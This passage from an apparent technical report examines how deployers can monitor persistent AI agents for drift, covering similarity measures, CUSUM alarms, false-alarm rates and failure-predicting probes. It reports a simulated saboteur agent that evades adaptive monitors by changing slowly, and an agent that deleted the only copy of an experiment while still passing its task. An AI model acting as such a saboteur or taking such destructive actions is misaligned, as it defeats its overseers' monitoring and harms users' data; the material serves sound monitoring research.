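Other measures compare how a layer arranges a whole set of inputs. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each question's activation on day one, and $Y$ the matrix for the same questions later. Both matrices must cover the same questions in the same order, so these measures work with empty-context and snapshot tests but not directly with live readings.

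Centred kernel alignment (CKA) first subtracts the average row from each matrix. It then forms $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, whose entries record how similar each pair of questions is, and compares the two:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|L\|}$$

Here $\langle K, L\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries of $K$ and $L$, and $\|K\| = \sqrt{\langle K, K\rangle}$. A value of 1 means the two arrangements match, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

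*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of representational similarity measures, lists the changes that leave CKA at 1, including rotating all the vectors together, scaling them by the same factor and shifting them by the same amount. Ignoring these changes makes sense when comparing separately trained networks, whose coordinates are arbitrary. But a persistent agent's weights are frozen, so its later layers and any probe read the same directions on day ninety as on day one, and a rotation that CKA ignores could disrupt both.

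The number of questions matters too. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) notes that ordinary CKA can be high even for unrelated representations when features greatly outnumber samples. A monitor with 50 questions and 4,000 features should therefore use the debiased version, which can also take negative values. However, *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a popular corrected estimator can give very small values for perfectly aligned representations when researchers sample only some inputs and some neurons. Recording the whole layer avoids the error from sampling neurons, but not the error from sampling inputs.

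Orthogonal Procrustes distance finds the rotation or reflection $Q$ that brings the two sets of vectors closest together and reports what is left:

$$d_{\text{Proc}}(X,Y) = \min_{Q}\|XQ - Y\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

The subscript $F$ denotes the square root of the sum of squared entries, and $*$ denotes the sum of the singular values. If the deployer centres both matrices and scales each to length one, the distance lies between 0 and 2. Like CKA, the distance does not change when a representation is rotated.

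*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) compared these measures by deleting principal components from a layer of BERT, a small language model, starting with the smallest. A change counted as detectable once it exceeded the distance between two networks trained from different random seeds. In the last layer, CKA reached that threshold only after 97% of the components were gone, when a probe's accuracy on a sentiment task had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes reached it at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%. CKA is less sensitive to these deletions because the few largest components dominate it. But a monitored agent does not vary from seed to seed, so its deployer could set a far lower threshold than this one.

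### Shesha, the split-half score

Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, proposes a measure of a single representation. It splits the coordinates at random into halves $A$ and $B$, and for each half computes the cosine distance between every pair of inputs. The resulting table of distances is a representational dissimilarity matrix, $D^{(A)}$ or $D^{(B)}$. The score, which Raju calls Shesha, is the average rank correlation $\rho_s$ between the two tables, usually over $K = 30$ random splits:

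$$\hat S(X) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho_s\!\left(D^{(A_k)}, D^{(B_k)}\right)$$

A Shesha score near 1 means that either half of the coordinates is enough to recover which inputs are close together. Rotating the representation can change the score because the halves depend on the choice of coordinates. When Raju rotated one representation onto its principal axes, Shesha fell from 0.903 to near zero while CKA stayed at 1.000. Conversely, removing the largest principal component cut CKA to 0.27 but left Shesha at 0.95.

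Shesha measures how redundantly a representation spreads its information, which is different from whether the representation has moved. Two quite different arrangements can both score 0.9. A low score is not a fault in itself either, since the vision model DINOv2 performs well on new tasks but ranked in the bottom quarter for Shesha on five of six data sets. To detect movement, a deployer can correlate the full distance table from day one with a later one and use

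$$\text{drift} = 1 - \rho_s(D_0, D_t).$$

Like CKA, this score compares two representations. It also loses Shesha's sensitivity to rotation, because rotation doesn't change the cosine distances between full vectors.

### A small example

Suppose a layer has two coordinates and the deployer monitors four questions. On day one the questions' vectors are $a = (2,0)$, $b = (0,1)$, $c = (-2,0)$ and $d = (0,-1)$. Later, $a$ and $b$ have swapped values, while $c$ and $d$ have not changed.

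The vectors average zero, so they need no centring. In the matrix $K$, the entries for $a$ with itself and $c$ with itself are 4, and the two entries for $a$ with $c$ are −4. The entries for $b$ and $d$ are 1 and −1 in the same pattern, and the rest are zero. The squares of the entries sum to 68. After the exchange, only the diagonal entries are non-zero in both matrices, and their products are 4, 4, 16 and 1, which sum to 25. CKA is therefore $25/68 = 0.37$.

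The table shows the results of this exchange, of rotating all four vectors by 90 degrees, and of shifting all four by three units along the first axis. Procrustes distance is calculated after centring and scaling the vectors.

| Measure | Exchange of $a$ and $b$ | Rotation by 90° | Common shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average projection on first axis (0 on day one) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Largest Mahalanobis distance (1.41 on day one) | 1.41 | 2.83 | 3.54 |
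| CKA (1 if unchanged) | 0.37 | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance (0 if unchanged) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drift in distance tables (0 if unchanged) | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

Each measure misses at least one change. The exchange leaves the same four positions occupied, so a monitor that tracks only the distribution of positions, and not which question occupies each one, detects nothing. The rotation leaves the average projection at zero, although the reading for $a$ falls from 2 to 0. The common shift, which resembles the one in the consciousness conversation, does not change CKA or Procrustes distance.

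If the weights are frozen, the deployer can also use the plain distance between each question's old and new vectors, which is above zero for all three changes. But any context moves the activations, so this distance is never zero in a snapshot test, and the deployer still has to establish how much movement is normal.

A large reading from any of these measures does not necessarily mean that behaviour has changed. The 2023 survey notes that the reverse inference is safer, because if two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer unless the final layer explains the difference.

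### The Geometric Canary study

*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, April 2026) tested which of these measures would make a good monitor. In these experiments, its drift score, called Shesha, is the drift between distance tables defined above.

The first experiment compared 23 pairs of open models with 0.14 to 7 billion parameters. Nearly every pair was a base model, which only continues text, and a version trained further to follow instructions. Each model read 200 short prompts, and Raju averaged the last layer's activations over the tokens of each prompt. Drift averaged 25.1% by the distance tables and 12.9% by CKA. In the Llama family the figures were 34.0% and 6.5%. The gap was widest on factual statements and narrowest on instructions.

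Raju interprets these results as showing that the measure is nearly twice as sensitive as CKA. But a percentage drop in rank correlation is not comparable to a percentage drop in CKA, so the larger number does not show that the measure detects changes better.

Raju later tested whether drift predicts worse performance. He added random noise to 26 sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a vector, at 51 strengths from 0 to 0.5. At each strength, a simple classifier judged the sentiment of sentences from their vectors. The rank correlation between drift and lost accuracy was 0.927 for the distance tables, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes. In 15 text-generating models altered with noise, lower-precision weights and small fine-tuning changes, the correlations were 0.915, 0.912 and 0.903. The three measures predicted worse performance about equally well in these tests.

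The claim of earlier warning is based on a threshold of 5% drift. As the noise increased, the distance tables crossed this threshold before CKA in 19 of the 26 models and tied with it in the other 7. "Earlier" here means at a weaker noise level, since the experiment did not track change over time. The lead was small. The average crossing was at a noise strength of 0.123 for the distance tables and 0.136 for CKA, a gap of little more than one 0.01 step in the noise. Across all 26 models, accuracy had fallen by 0.4% at strength 0.10 and by 1.4% at 0.15, so both measures crossed the threshold at about the same loss of accuracy.

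The distance tables warn earlier than CKA largely because the same threshold was applied to both measures, which have different scales. At strength 0.10, average drift was 5.4% by the distance tables and 3.9% by CKA, so a CKA alarm set at 4% would have gone off at nearly the same point.

Raju measured false alarms after small changes made with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a compact set of extra weights to a frozen model. When accuracy had fallen by less than 1%, the distance tables and CKA each raised an alarm 7.3% of the time, while Procrustes did so 44% of the time. A chart in the same paper instead gives 6.5% for the distance tables and 38.7% for Procrustes. At the smallest change, Procrustes showed 1.50% drift and the distance tables showed 0.04%. Procrustes counts movement in every direction equally, so tiny changes in thousands of minor directions add up.

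These false-alarm rates also depend on the threshold. Across all thresholds, the AUC on the LoRA changes was 0.990 for the distance tables, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA. With each threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, the distance tables detected 90.2% of the real losses and Procrustes 85.4%. A deployer who calibrates each measure separately would see a difference of about five percentage points in detection, rather than a sixfold difference in false alarms. This also helps to reconcile the study with the BERT experiments, in which Procrustes did well. Procrustes is sensitive to small changes, and whether that helps or hurts depends on whether the threshold suits its scale.

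Raju attributes Shesha's advantage over CKA to its sensitivity to rotation. That explanation fits the split-half score, but the drift score used in these experiments is unaffected by rotation, as is CKA. A more plausible reason for the different readings is that the drift score uses ranks, which treat all pairs of questions alike instead of favouring the largest components.

The paper also reports that a version of Shesha using task labels predicted how strongly steering would affect sentence-embedding models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. The version without labels, which is the practical one for continuous monitoring, had a correlation of about 0.10 on a real sentiment task. A stable reading from that version is therefore not evidence that a deployer could correct the agent by steering it.

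The study did not include a running agent. Every change was either a change to the model or added noise, which an empty-context test is meant to detect. The effect of forty compactions or a month of notes on these scores is untested. The study also used only the last layer, whose activations become sparser as inputs grow longer.

### Adding up small deviations

Once a measure gives one number per check, the deployer needs a rule for when to act. An alarm on any reading more than three standard deviations from normal works for sudden, large changes. It is slow on small lasting ones because it judges each reading alone. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up evidence across readings. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of course slides, gives it in this form:

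$$C_n = \max(0,\; C_{n-1} + z_n - k), \qquad \text{alarm when } C_n > h$$

Here $z_n$ is the reading minus its baseline average, divided by its baseline standard deviation. Subtracting the allowance $k$ at every check makes normal readings pull the sum towards zero. The best choice for $k$ is half the shift the deployer wants to detect. The threshold $h$ sets the trade-off between detection speed and false alarms.

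To catch a shift of one standard deviation, let $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$. Suppose the shift happens just before the first reading below:

| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_n$ | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| $C_n$ | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 5.3 |

The alarm goes off at the tenth check, although no single reading comes close to three standard deviations. After the shift, readings average 1 and the allowance subtracts 0.5, so the sum rises by about 0.5 per check and reaches the threshold of 5 after about 10 checks.

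Siegmund's approximation gives the average number of checks before an alarm:

$$\text{average run length} \approx \frac{e^{2kb} - 2kb - 1}{2k^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166$$

If the agent does not change, these settings give about 938 checks between false alarms. For a shift of one standard deviation, replacing $k$ with $k - 1$ in the formula gives 10.3 checks to detect it. A rule based on single readings with the same false alarm rate would need about 52. When the readings are independent and the shift is the size the deployer tuned the rule for, no other rule with as few false alarms is faster on average.

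The sum also helps date the change, which probably began just after the sum was last at zero. A second sum for falling readings is usually necessary, because a problem can raise or lower a score. Running both sums halves the time between false alarms, here to about 469 checks. With hourly snapshot tests, one healthy agent would set off a false alarm about every 20 days, and a hundred such agents would set off about five a day.

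All these figures assume that the deployer knows the baseline exactly. If the deployer estimates it by averaging 20 readings and the average is one standard error too low, every later reading appears 0.22 standard deviations too high. The one-sided rule's time between false alarms then drops from 938 checks to about 170.

A CUSUM can monitor a whole vector by summing log-likelihood ratios, which compare how well a "changed" and an "unchanged" distribution explain each observation. Its performance then depends on having the right distributions. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used this method to detect the token at which a model begins to make things up within a single answer. A version that assumed normal distributions for 33 features was slow, with a delay of 41 tokens, because the features did not fit that assumption.

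### Correlated steps

The guarantees assume that, until something changes, the readings are independent draws from one distribution. An agent's steps are not independent, because each step's context contains most of the previous step's context. A high reading tends to be followed by another, and the CUSUM counts both as separate evidence.

Bourazas reports that in a CUSUM designed for 200 checks between false alarms, a correlation of 0.5 between successive readings cuts the interval to 38. The standard remedy is to predict each reading from the previous one and apply the alarm rule to the prediction errors, which are roughly independent while nothing has changed.

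The remedy slows detection. After a lasting shift, the previous reading has shifted too, so the prediction already includes part of the change. With a correlation of 0.5, it includes half, and a shift of one standard deviation in the readings becomes a shift of about 0.58 standard deviations in the errors. The rule above would then take roughly 28 checks to catch it instead of 10.

SHIFT-JEV sets its alarm levels by simulation instead of by formula, so that at most 5% of streams without a shift raise an alarm. It combines a CUSUM with two other tests. One compares the distribution of recent readings with the reference distribution and can detect a change in spread even when the average stays the same. The other checks whether the model has begun to choose some answers more often. The simulated streams need to be as strongly correlated as the real ones, or more than 5% of real streams without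 a shift will raise an alarm.

### Changing tasks and moving baselines

A change in the mix of tasks can set off the alarm even if the agent has not changed. Suppose readings average 0 standard deviations on coding tasks and −2 on personal conversations. If personal conversations grow from 10% of the work to 40%, the overall average falls from −0.2 to −0.8, and a CUSUM for falling readings will eventually go off. Separate baselines for each kind of task prevent these false alarms, and so do snapshot tests.

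Some deployers might prefer a baseline that moves with the agent, so that alarms mark only departures from its recent past. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that answered 50 questions and learned from one another. The right answers to ten of the questions changed over time, so healthy agents had to change as well. They embedded the agents' answers as vectors and reduced the whole group's state at each step to one number. Alarm limits fixed during an early period gave repeated false alarms as the group learned, while limits based on the previous 200 steps did not.

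Helm and colleagues then turned one agent into a saboteur that gave a meaningless stock reply to other agents' questions up to 75% of the time. When it reached that rate within 10 steps, the moving limits detected it. When it took 800 steps, the limits shifted as the group changed, and the group's state stayed mostly within them. The other agents' accuracy fell slowly and settled at a lower level. They also prove that a slow enough saboteur can always shift the group, up to some ceiling, without their adaptive method detecting it, and they conjecture that every monitor faces the same trade-off.

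If a single agent's readings rise steadily by 0.01 standard deviations per step, each reading is only about 1 standard deviation above the average of the previous 200, so an alarm set at three standard deviations above that average will rarely go off. After 1,000 steps, though, the readings are 10 standard deviations above where they started. A deployer who wants to allow learning but not unlimited drift can compare readings with both the recent average and the original baseline, using a wide limit for the original. The alarm on the original baseline will still go off if the agent has legitimately learned a great deal.

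### How much one run can show

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, applied five sequential detectors, including CUSUM, to scores from 100-turn conversations. In each conversation, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B or Gemma 3 12B had to track something like a budget or warehouse stock and give one exact answer per turn. The scores measured accuracy and the quality of the written reasoning, but monitoring activations poses the same statistical difficulties.

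When the models worked from the full conversation, they answered about 60% of questions correctly over the first five turns but only about 10% from turn 21 onwards. Accuracy fell even in conversations whose questions never got harder, which Şenol had planned to use as examples of normal behaviour. The decline began before any detector had a baseline. For accuracy, most configurations had no threshold that kept false alarms at 5%. A deployer who records a baseline during an agent's first week risks the same mistake if the agent changes most in that week.

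The monitor also had a blind period before turn 40, when it could not raise an alarm because it averaged over 20 turns and then discarded its first 20 averages. One of the planned changes came at turn 34, within this period.

Short runs also contain little information. Suppose a monitor averages right-or-wrong results over the last $W$ turns, pooled over $m$ conversations. Şenol shows that it can detect a drop in accuracy from $p_0$ to $p_1$ only if the drop is at least

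$$\delta \geq \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{\sqrt{mW}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm probability, $\beta$ is the chance of detection and each $z$ is the matching point on the bell curve. Take an accuracy of 0.8, a window of 20 turns, 5% false alarms and an 80% chance of detection. The smallest detectable drop is 0.24 with one conversation, 0.10 with six and 0.05 with eighteen. Real detectors did worse in simulation, because they look many times and every look is another chance of a false alarm. With one conversation they needed a drop of about 0.5, and with six about 0.2.

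Pooling suits a deployer who runs many similar agents and wants to catch a fault that affects them all. It is much less useful for finding a single agent whose notes have gone wrong. For that, the deployer needs more readings from each agent, which can come from asking many questions at each snapshot.

Confirming that a false-alarm rate is low takes many healthy streams. If $n$ independent healthy streams produce no alarm, the deployer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. For the 12 streams in some of Şenol's tests, that bound is 22%. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 streams without an alarm. A threshold set on one model may also not work on another. Şenol set a threshold on GPT-4o-mini that gave no false alarms in 12 stable conversations, but the same threshold gave 3 in 12 with Llama-3 70B.

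### When real problems are rare

Consider a deployer whose agents go through 50,000 checks a day, with an alarm that wrongly goes off on 1% of healthy checks. That produces about 500 false alarms a day. If 5 checks a day involve a real problem and the alarm catches all of them, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{5}{5 + 500} \approx 1\%.$$

The alarm already catches every real change, so only reducing false alarms can improve this figure. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01% per check. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent healthy checks with no alarms, and more if the steps are correlated.

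It also matters whether a false-alarm rate is per check or per stream. Over a stream of 100 independent checks, a rate of 1% per check gives a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, well above SHIFT-JEV's 5% per stream.

Staff would have less to read if a second test had to confirm each alarm. If that test also had a 1% false-alarm rate, made its errors independently and caught 90% of real problems, then on average the 500 false alarms would fall to 5 and the real ones to 4.5. Repeating the same probe on the same context would not help, because frozen weights will return the same reading. The second test has to use different evidence, such as the agent's replies to new questions with known answers, or the contents of its files.

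## Do internal signals give warning before outcomes go wrong?

An alarm helps only if it goes off while someone can still act on it. The quantity that matters is the lead time,

$$L = t_{\text{harm}} - t_{\text{alarm}},$$

which is the number of steps or hours between the alarm and the harm it foretells. Neither Raju's warning claim nor Lu and colleagues' link between the Assistant Axis and harmful replies rests on a measured lead time.

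### Why outcomes are a late signal

A deployer learns the outcome of a task only when the task ends, and by then the decisive mistake may have happened many steps earlier. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 recorded runs in which agents fixed software bugs, worked in a terminal or analysed biological data. Annotators looked in each run for the earliest decision that was wrong given the evidence the agent had and that led away from a solution. They found such a decision in 1,122 of the runs.

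The agent failed the task in 69.5% of those runs. In 38.5%, a judge model found no sign in the agent's later reasoning that it had noticed the mistake. When agents did notice, an error message had usually alerted them, and they caught the mistake unprompted in only about one run in seven. The end of a failed run also rarely reveals the failure, since the last step was correct when taken on its own in about 84% of failed software and terminal runs.

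A failing run can continue long after its first mistake. In a released benchmark of failed terminal runs, the median first mistake came at step 7 and the median run lasted 24 steps. An alarm at the first mistake would have come with roughly two thirds of a typical run remaining.

Mistakes also cluster. In software tasks, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as one error causing the next. Some of the clustering probably arises because agents make more errors throughout a hard task than an easy one, so pooling the two would show clusters even if no error caused another.

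Some harm never appears in the outcome. One agent ran out of disk space, deleted a directory that held the only copy of an experiment and still passed its task. A safety audit of the runs found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. To prevent such harm, an alarm has to come before the action, because checking outcomes faster would not prevent it.

Even an early alarm may help little if it only alerts the agent to a mistake. In software tasks, agents recovered from 76% of first mistakes whether or not they noticed them, while in terminal tasks they recovered from 18% of those they noticed and 16% of those they missed. Another 588 runs, or 43% of all failures, went wrong gradually, with no single mistake for an alarm to catch.

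It is difficult to find mistakes early by reading the transcript. Rahman and colleagues gave six strong models complete transcripts of failed runs and asked them to identify the step where the first mistake occurred. The best model found it in 27% of software runs and 32% of terminal runs. This is one reason to examine the model's internal signals instead.

### Probes that predict failure

*Goal-Drift Probes* reports the strongest result. The agent, Qwen2.5 7B, alternated between written reasoning and actions in ALFWorld, the simulated household that Mehta and Datta also used. Linear probes on its activations predicted three steps in advance that a run would fail, with an AUC of 0.989. Baselines that used the agent's behaviour did far worse, as did two controls for chance performance, random projections of the activations and probes trained on shuffled labels. The result held for task types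 absent from the training data, and for Llama 3 8B, where the AUC was 0.97 to 0.98.

On two collections of runs with new random seeds, the AUC was 0.88 to 0.91, and on a separate set of about 970 runs it was 0.88 to 0.90. These are better estimates than 0.989 of the AUC a deployer would get. If the scores of successful and failing runs follow bell curves of equal width, and the deployer accepts false alarms on 5% of successful runs, the deployer would catch about 94% of failures with an AUC of 0.989 but only about 57% with an AUC of 0.90.

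Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, tried to predict failure even earlier, to stop hopeless runs and save computation. They ran three small open models 800 times each on TextCraft, a game about making items from recipes, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. After each round of action and response, a separate probe read the activation at the last token of the agent's action and predicted whether the run would eventually fail.

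On TextCraft, the probe for Qwen2.5 7B had an AUC of 0.86 after the first action. On WebShop, the probe for Qwen3 1.7B started close to chance, at 0.591, but reached 0.896 by the third round. A scorer that used only easily measured outward signs, such as token probabilities, output length and the number of error messages, was barely better than chance in the first round and became useful only around the third or fourth. Adding those signs to the probe did not improve it.

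In the best case, Ruan and colleagues cut generated tokens by 60.2% while letting about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded finish. But a signal good enough to save computation may still provide no information about drift.

### What the step-index control rules out

A probe can appear to predict failure when it only detects how long the agent has been running. Successful agents stop when they finish the task, while failing ones often continue until they reach a step limit. If successful runs last 10 steps and failing runs last 30, a probe applied three steps before the end is applied at step 7 in successful runs and step 27 in failing ones, so it could separate them perfectly by step number alone.

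*Goal-Drift Probes* addresses this by removing all linear information about the step number from the activations before training the probe. The simplest way to do this is to fit a straight line to each coordinate of the activation,

$$h_t = a + b\,t + r_t,$$

and train the probe on the remainder $r_t$ alone. After the study's version of this correction, the AUC was still at least 0.939 at every layer. The probe was therefore not simply reading a number that rises steadily with each step.

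The correction leaves in information that depends nonlinearly on the step number. If one coordinate equals $t^2$ over steps 1 to 9, the best straight-line fit leaves residuals of 9.3 at steps 1 and 9 and −6.7 at step 5, so a probe could still tell the middle of the run from its ends. The correction also leaves in anything else that differs between failing and successful runs, including repeated error messages in the context and task difficulty.

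A stricter control compares only runs that have reached the same step. Ruan and colleagues did this by training a separate probe for each round on the runs still going at that round, so the probe could not use the step number to predict failure. Their results show that activations can predict failure without any information about elapsed time, but not what information in the activations predicts it.

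### Predicting failure is not detecting drift

After its first action, an agent has no history to drift from, since its context holds only the instructions, the task and that action. A probe that predicts failure at that point with an AUC of 0.86 must be detecting something other than drift, most likely the difficulty of the task.

Difficulty alone can produce impressive numbers. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, and a probe does nothing but tell the two halves apart. Of the failed runs, 90% come from the hard half, and of the successful runs, 90% come from the easy half. With ties counted as half, the probe's AUC is

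$$0.9 \times 0.9 + \tfrac12\,(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.90.$$

The probe would score this well even though the agent is perfectly stationary and the probe can't distinguish a good run from a bad run on the same task.

Both failure studies guard against a simpler version of this problem, in which a probe memorises which tasks tend to fail. Ruan and colleagues did this by keeping each task entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. A probe could still learn general signs of difficulty, such as a long recipe. *Goal-Drift Probes* reports that a probe could identify the agent's current task with 83.4% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each task), so activations contain the kind of information from which a probe could infer difficulty.

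The TextCraft data could help settle the question because they include eight runs of each of 100 tasks. All eight runs of a task start from the same prompt, so their activations at the end of the prompt are identical, and a probe on those activations could not separate the task's successes from its failures. Ruan and colleagues read the activation after the first action, which can differ between runs, so their probe may also detect a bad opening move. Computing the AUC separately within each task would show how much of the 0.86 comes from differences between runs and how much from differences between tasks.

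Evidence from another setting suggests that probes often detect the model's situation rather than its upcoming action. Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, tested whether activations reveal a harmful reply or tool call before the model produces it. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes identified the subject area of the prompt almost perfectly (AUC 0.999). The best probe for future behaviour had an AUC of 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject area and tested on another gave no improvement in five of six cases.

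In a second test, Fomin and colleagues found a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B from the original. They then checked 342 cases in which a Qwen model continued an unsafe course of action that the prompt had begun. The reading along this direction never crossed its alarm threshold, so the direction was not a usable monitor despite the perfect separation.

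The right response to a high probe score depends on its cause. If the task is hard, clearing the agent's memory will not help, but a stronger model or a person might. If the score is high because of what the agent has accumulated, a fresh copy should do better on the same task. A probe can also miss drift that matters, since an agent that gradually becomes ruder or more verbose may still complete every task.

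### Attention, distance and entropy

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, tracked how a model changes while it writes a single answer. They combined three quantities at each token. $A_t$ is the average attention that the last layer gives to the prompt, where attention is the weight a model puts on each earlier token when it computes the next. $D_t = \|h_t - h_0\|$ is the distance between the current activation and the activation at the end of the prompt. $E_t$ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. They call the combination the Fatigue Index:

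$$F_t = 0.40\,\phi_A(A_t) + 0.35\,\phi_E(E_t) + 0.25\,\phi_D(D_t)$$

Each $\phi$ converts its quantity to a scale from 0 to 1. The index rises when attention to the prompt falls, when the distance grows, or when entropy leaves a range the researchers chose as healthy.

Most of the experiments used OPT-2.7B, a small, old model, on 27,405 answers of at most 120 tokens. The outcome was repetition, measured as the share of repeated word sequences. The index's rank correlation with repetition was 0.82 to 0.86 over whole answers but only 0.38 to 0.43 over the first 20 tokens. Marwah and colleagues say the index is not meant to give a strong early warning.

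Even the correlation over whole answers overstates what the index contributes. Repetitive text is predictable and so has low entropy, so the entropy part of the index measures nearly the same thing as the outcome. Attention to the prompt has the largest weight in the index, but on its own it had an AUC of 0.31 for severe repetition. Severely repetitive answers therefore tended to come with more attention to the prompt, the opposite of what the index assumes.

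Another problem with using $D_t$ for a persistent agent is that it compares activations at different tokens, which differ as the text changes even if nothing is wrong. Snapshot tests with fixed questions avoid this problem.

### Confidence that becomes informative only at the end

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's uncertainty partway through a long research task can predict failure. Five open models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, each attempted 646 hard questions eight times, searching the web and reading pages to find answers. At every step the model stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers also computed four measures of uncertainty from its token probabilities.

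At the end of the run, the last stated confidence separated right from wrong answers well, with an average AUC of 0.85. At the halfway point, no measure averaged an AUC above 0.60, and even after 90% of the run none reached 0.70. Combining the measures did not help.

Li and colleagues attribute this to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, the agent abandoned its line of search at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times in the average run. Confidence in a line of search that the agent later drops does little to predict whether the final answer is correct. After the last change of direction, confidence predicted correctness better. To check whether difficulty explained this, they sorted one model's BrowseComp questions into three difficulty levels. Within each level, the AUC was 0.49 to 0.57 just before the last change and 0.74 to 0.82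 five steps after it. A monitor can't use this while the agent is working, because nobody knows which change will be the last.

The midway signal was stronger in coding, where earlier actions constrain later ones. The table compares the AUC of stated confidence on the research questions and on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, at different points in the run.

| Model | Task | 20% | 50% | 70% | End |
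|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | Research | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.7 | Terminal | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Research | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Terminal | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Research | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Terminal | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Li and colleagues also found that restarting the task after a low-confidence answer gave better accuracy for the same number of steps than making the agent stop and reconsider whenever its confidence dropped. Web searches have no lasting effects, so a search agent can restart without having anything to undo. Restarting doesn't reverse a wrong email or a deleted file, so an agent that takes such actions needs a warning before the last step.

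These results concern what models state and the probabilities they assign to tokens, not their activations, so they do not directly contradict the findings from failure probes. Ruan and colleagues also found that easily measured outward signs were weak early in a run. However, some outward signs are informative earlier. When another model read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp transcripts for patterns such as repeated failed searches, its AUC at the halfway point was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence. These studies did not test whether activation probes would do even better on long research tasks.

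### Violations without a gradual run-up

In a small exploratory experiment, Llama 3.1 70B held 26 long dialogues under instructions such as never using contractions. It broke its instructions in 21 of them, and in 20 of those the change was sharp, most often around turn 10. The experimenter expected activations to become more variable as a violation approached, as happens in some physical systems before an abrupt change. This could have served as an early warning, but the experiment found no such increase.

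Activations at turn 5 predicted which dialogues would later end in a violation with 71.4% accuracy, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. All 12 dialogues that tested safety instructions ended in a violation, so only the 14 about contractions could test the prediction. Nine of those ended in a violation, so always predicting one would be right 64% of the time. Using the activations gave only one more correct prediction, and with 80 layers to choose from, some layer could easily do that well by luck.

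The experiment recorded activations only every fifth turn, so a change that built up over three or four turns would also have looked sudden. In any case, a first contraction is all-or-nothing. If the model has the same small chance of slipping at every turn and then imitates its own slip, it will comply for a long time and then break abruptly. No signal could then predict when the break will come, because the turn before it is no different from any earlier one. A monitor could at most detect the slip quickly and stop it from spreading.

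### Timing one failure against another

*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) tested agents on puzzles that involved moving objects, finding a way through locked rooms or calling tools in the right order. At every step, the agent wrote down what it believed about the current state, such as where each object was, and a simulator recorded the true state. The researchers could therefore find when the agent's written state became mostly wrong in each run, when the agent first attempted an impossible action, and which happened first.

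In 71% to 78% of failed runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, the written state went wrong before the model first attempted an impossible action, with a median lead of two steps. In most of the other failed runs, both happened at the same step, and the impossible action almost never came first. In the object puzzles, Haiku's written state was 84% accurate three steps before its first impossible action and 39% accurate at the attempt itself.

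The lead may not carry over to a working alarm. Song and Cai computed it only for failed runs in which both events occurred, so it does not show how often the written state went wrong without a bad action following, which would be a false alarm. Computing the lead also requires a record of the true state, which deployers seldom have. But the method is sound because it identifies when a hidden error and a visible one occur in the same run, and experimenters could also apply it to activations.

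### What a decisive experiment would look like

To show that an internal signal warns of drift, an experimenter would have to compare results on the same task as the same agent ages. The studies of failure probes and confidence measures instead compare different runs, most of which start with an empty memory.

Suppose an experimenter runs 30 persistent agents for 90 days and saves each agent's full state on days 0, 10, 30, 60 and 90. Copies of each saved state attempt the same 50 tasks four times each, and the experimenter then discards the copies. The experimenter applies a probe to each copy's activations after it has read the task but before it acts. The experimenter also records behaviour during the task, such as invalid tool calls and skipped checks, and whether the task succeeds.

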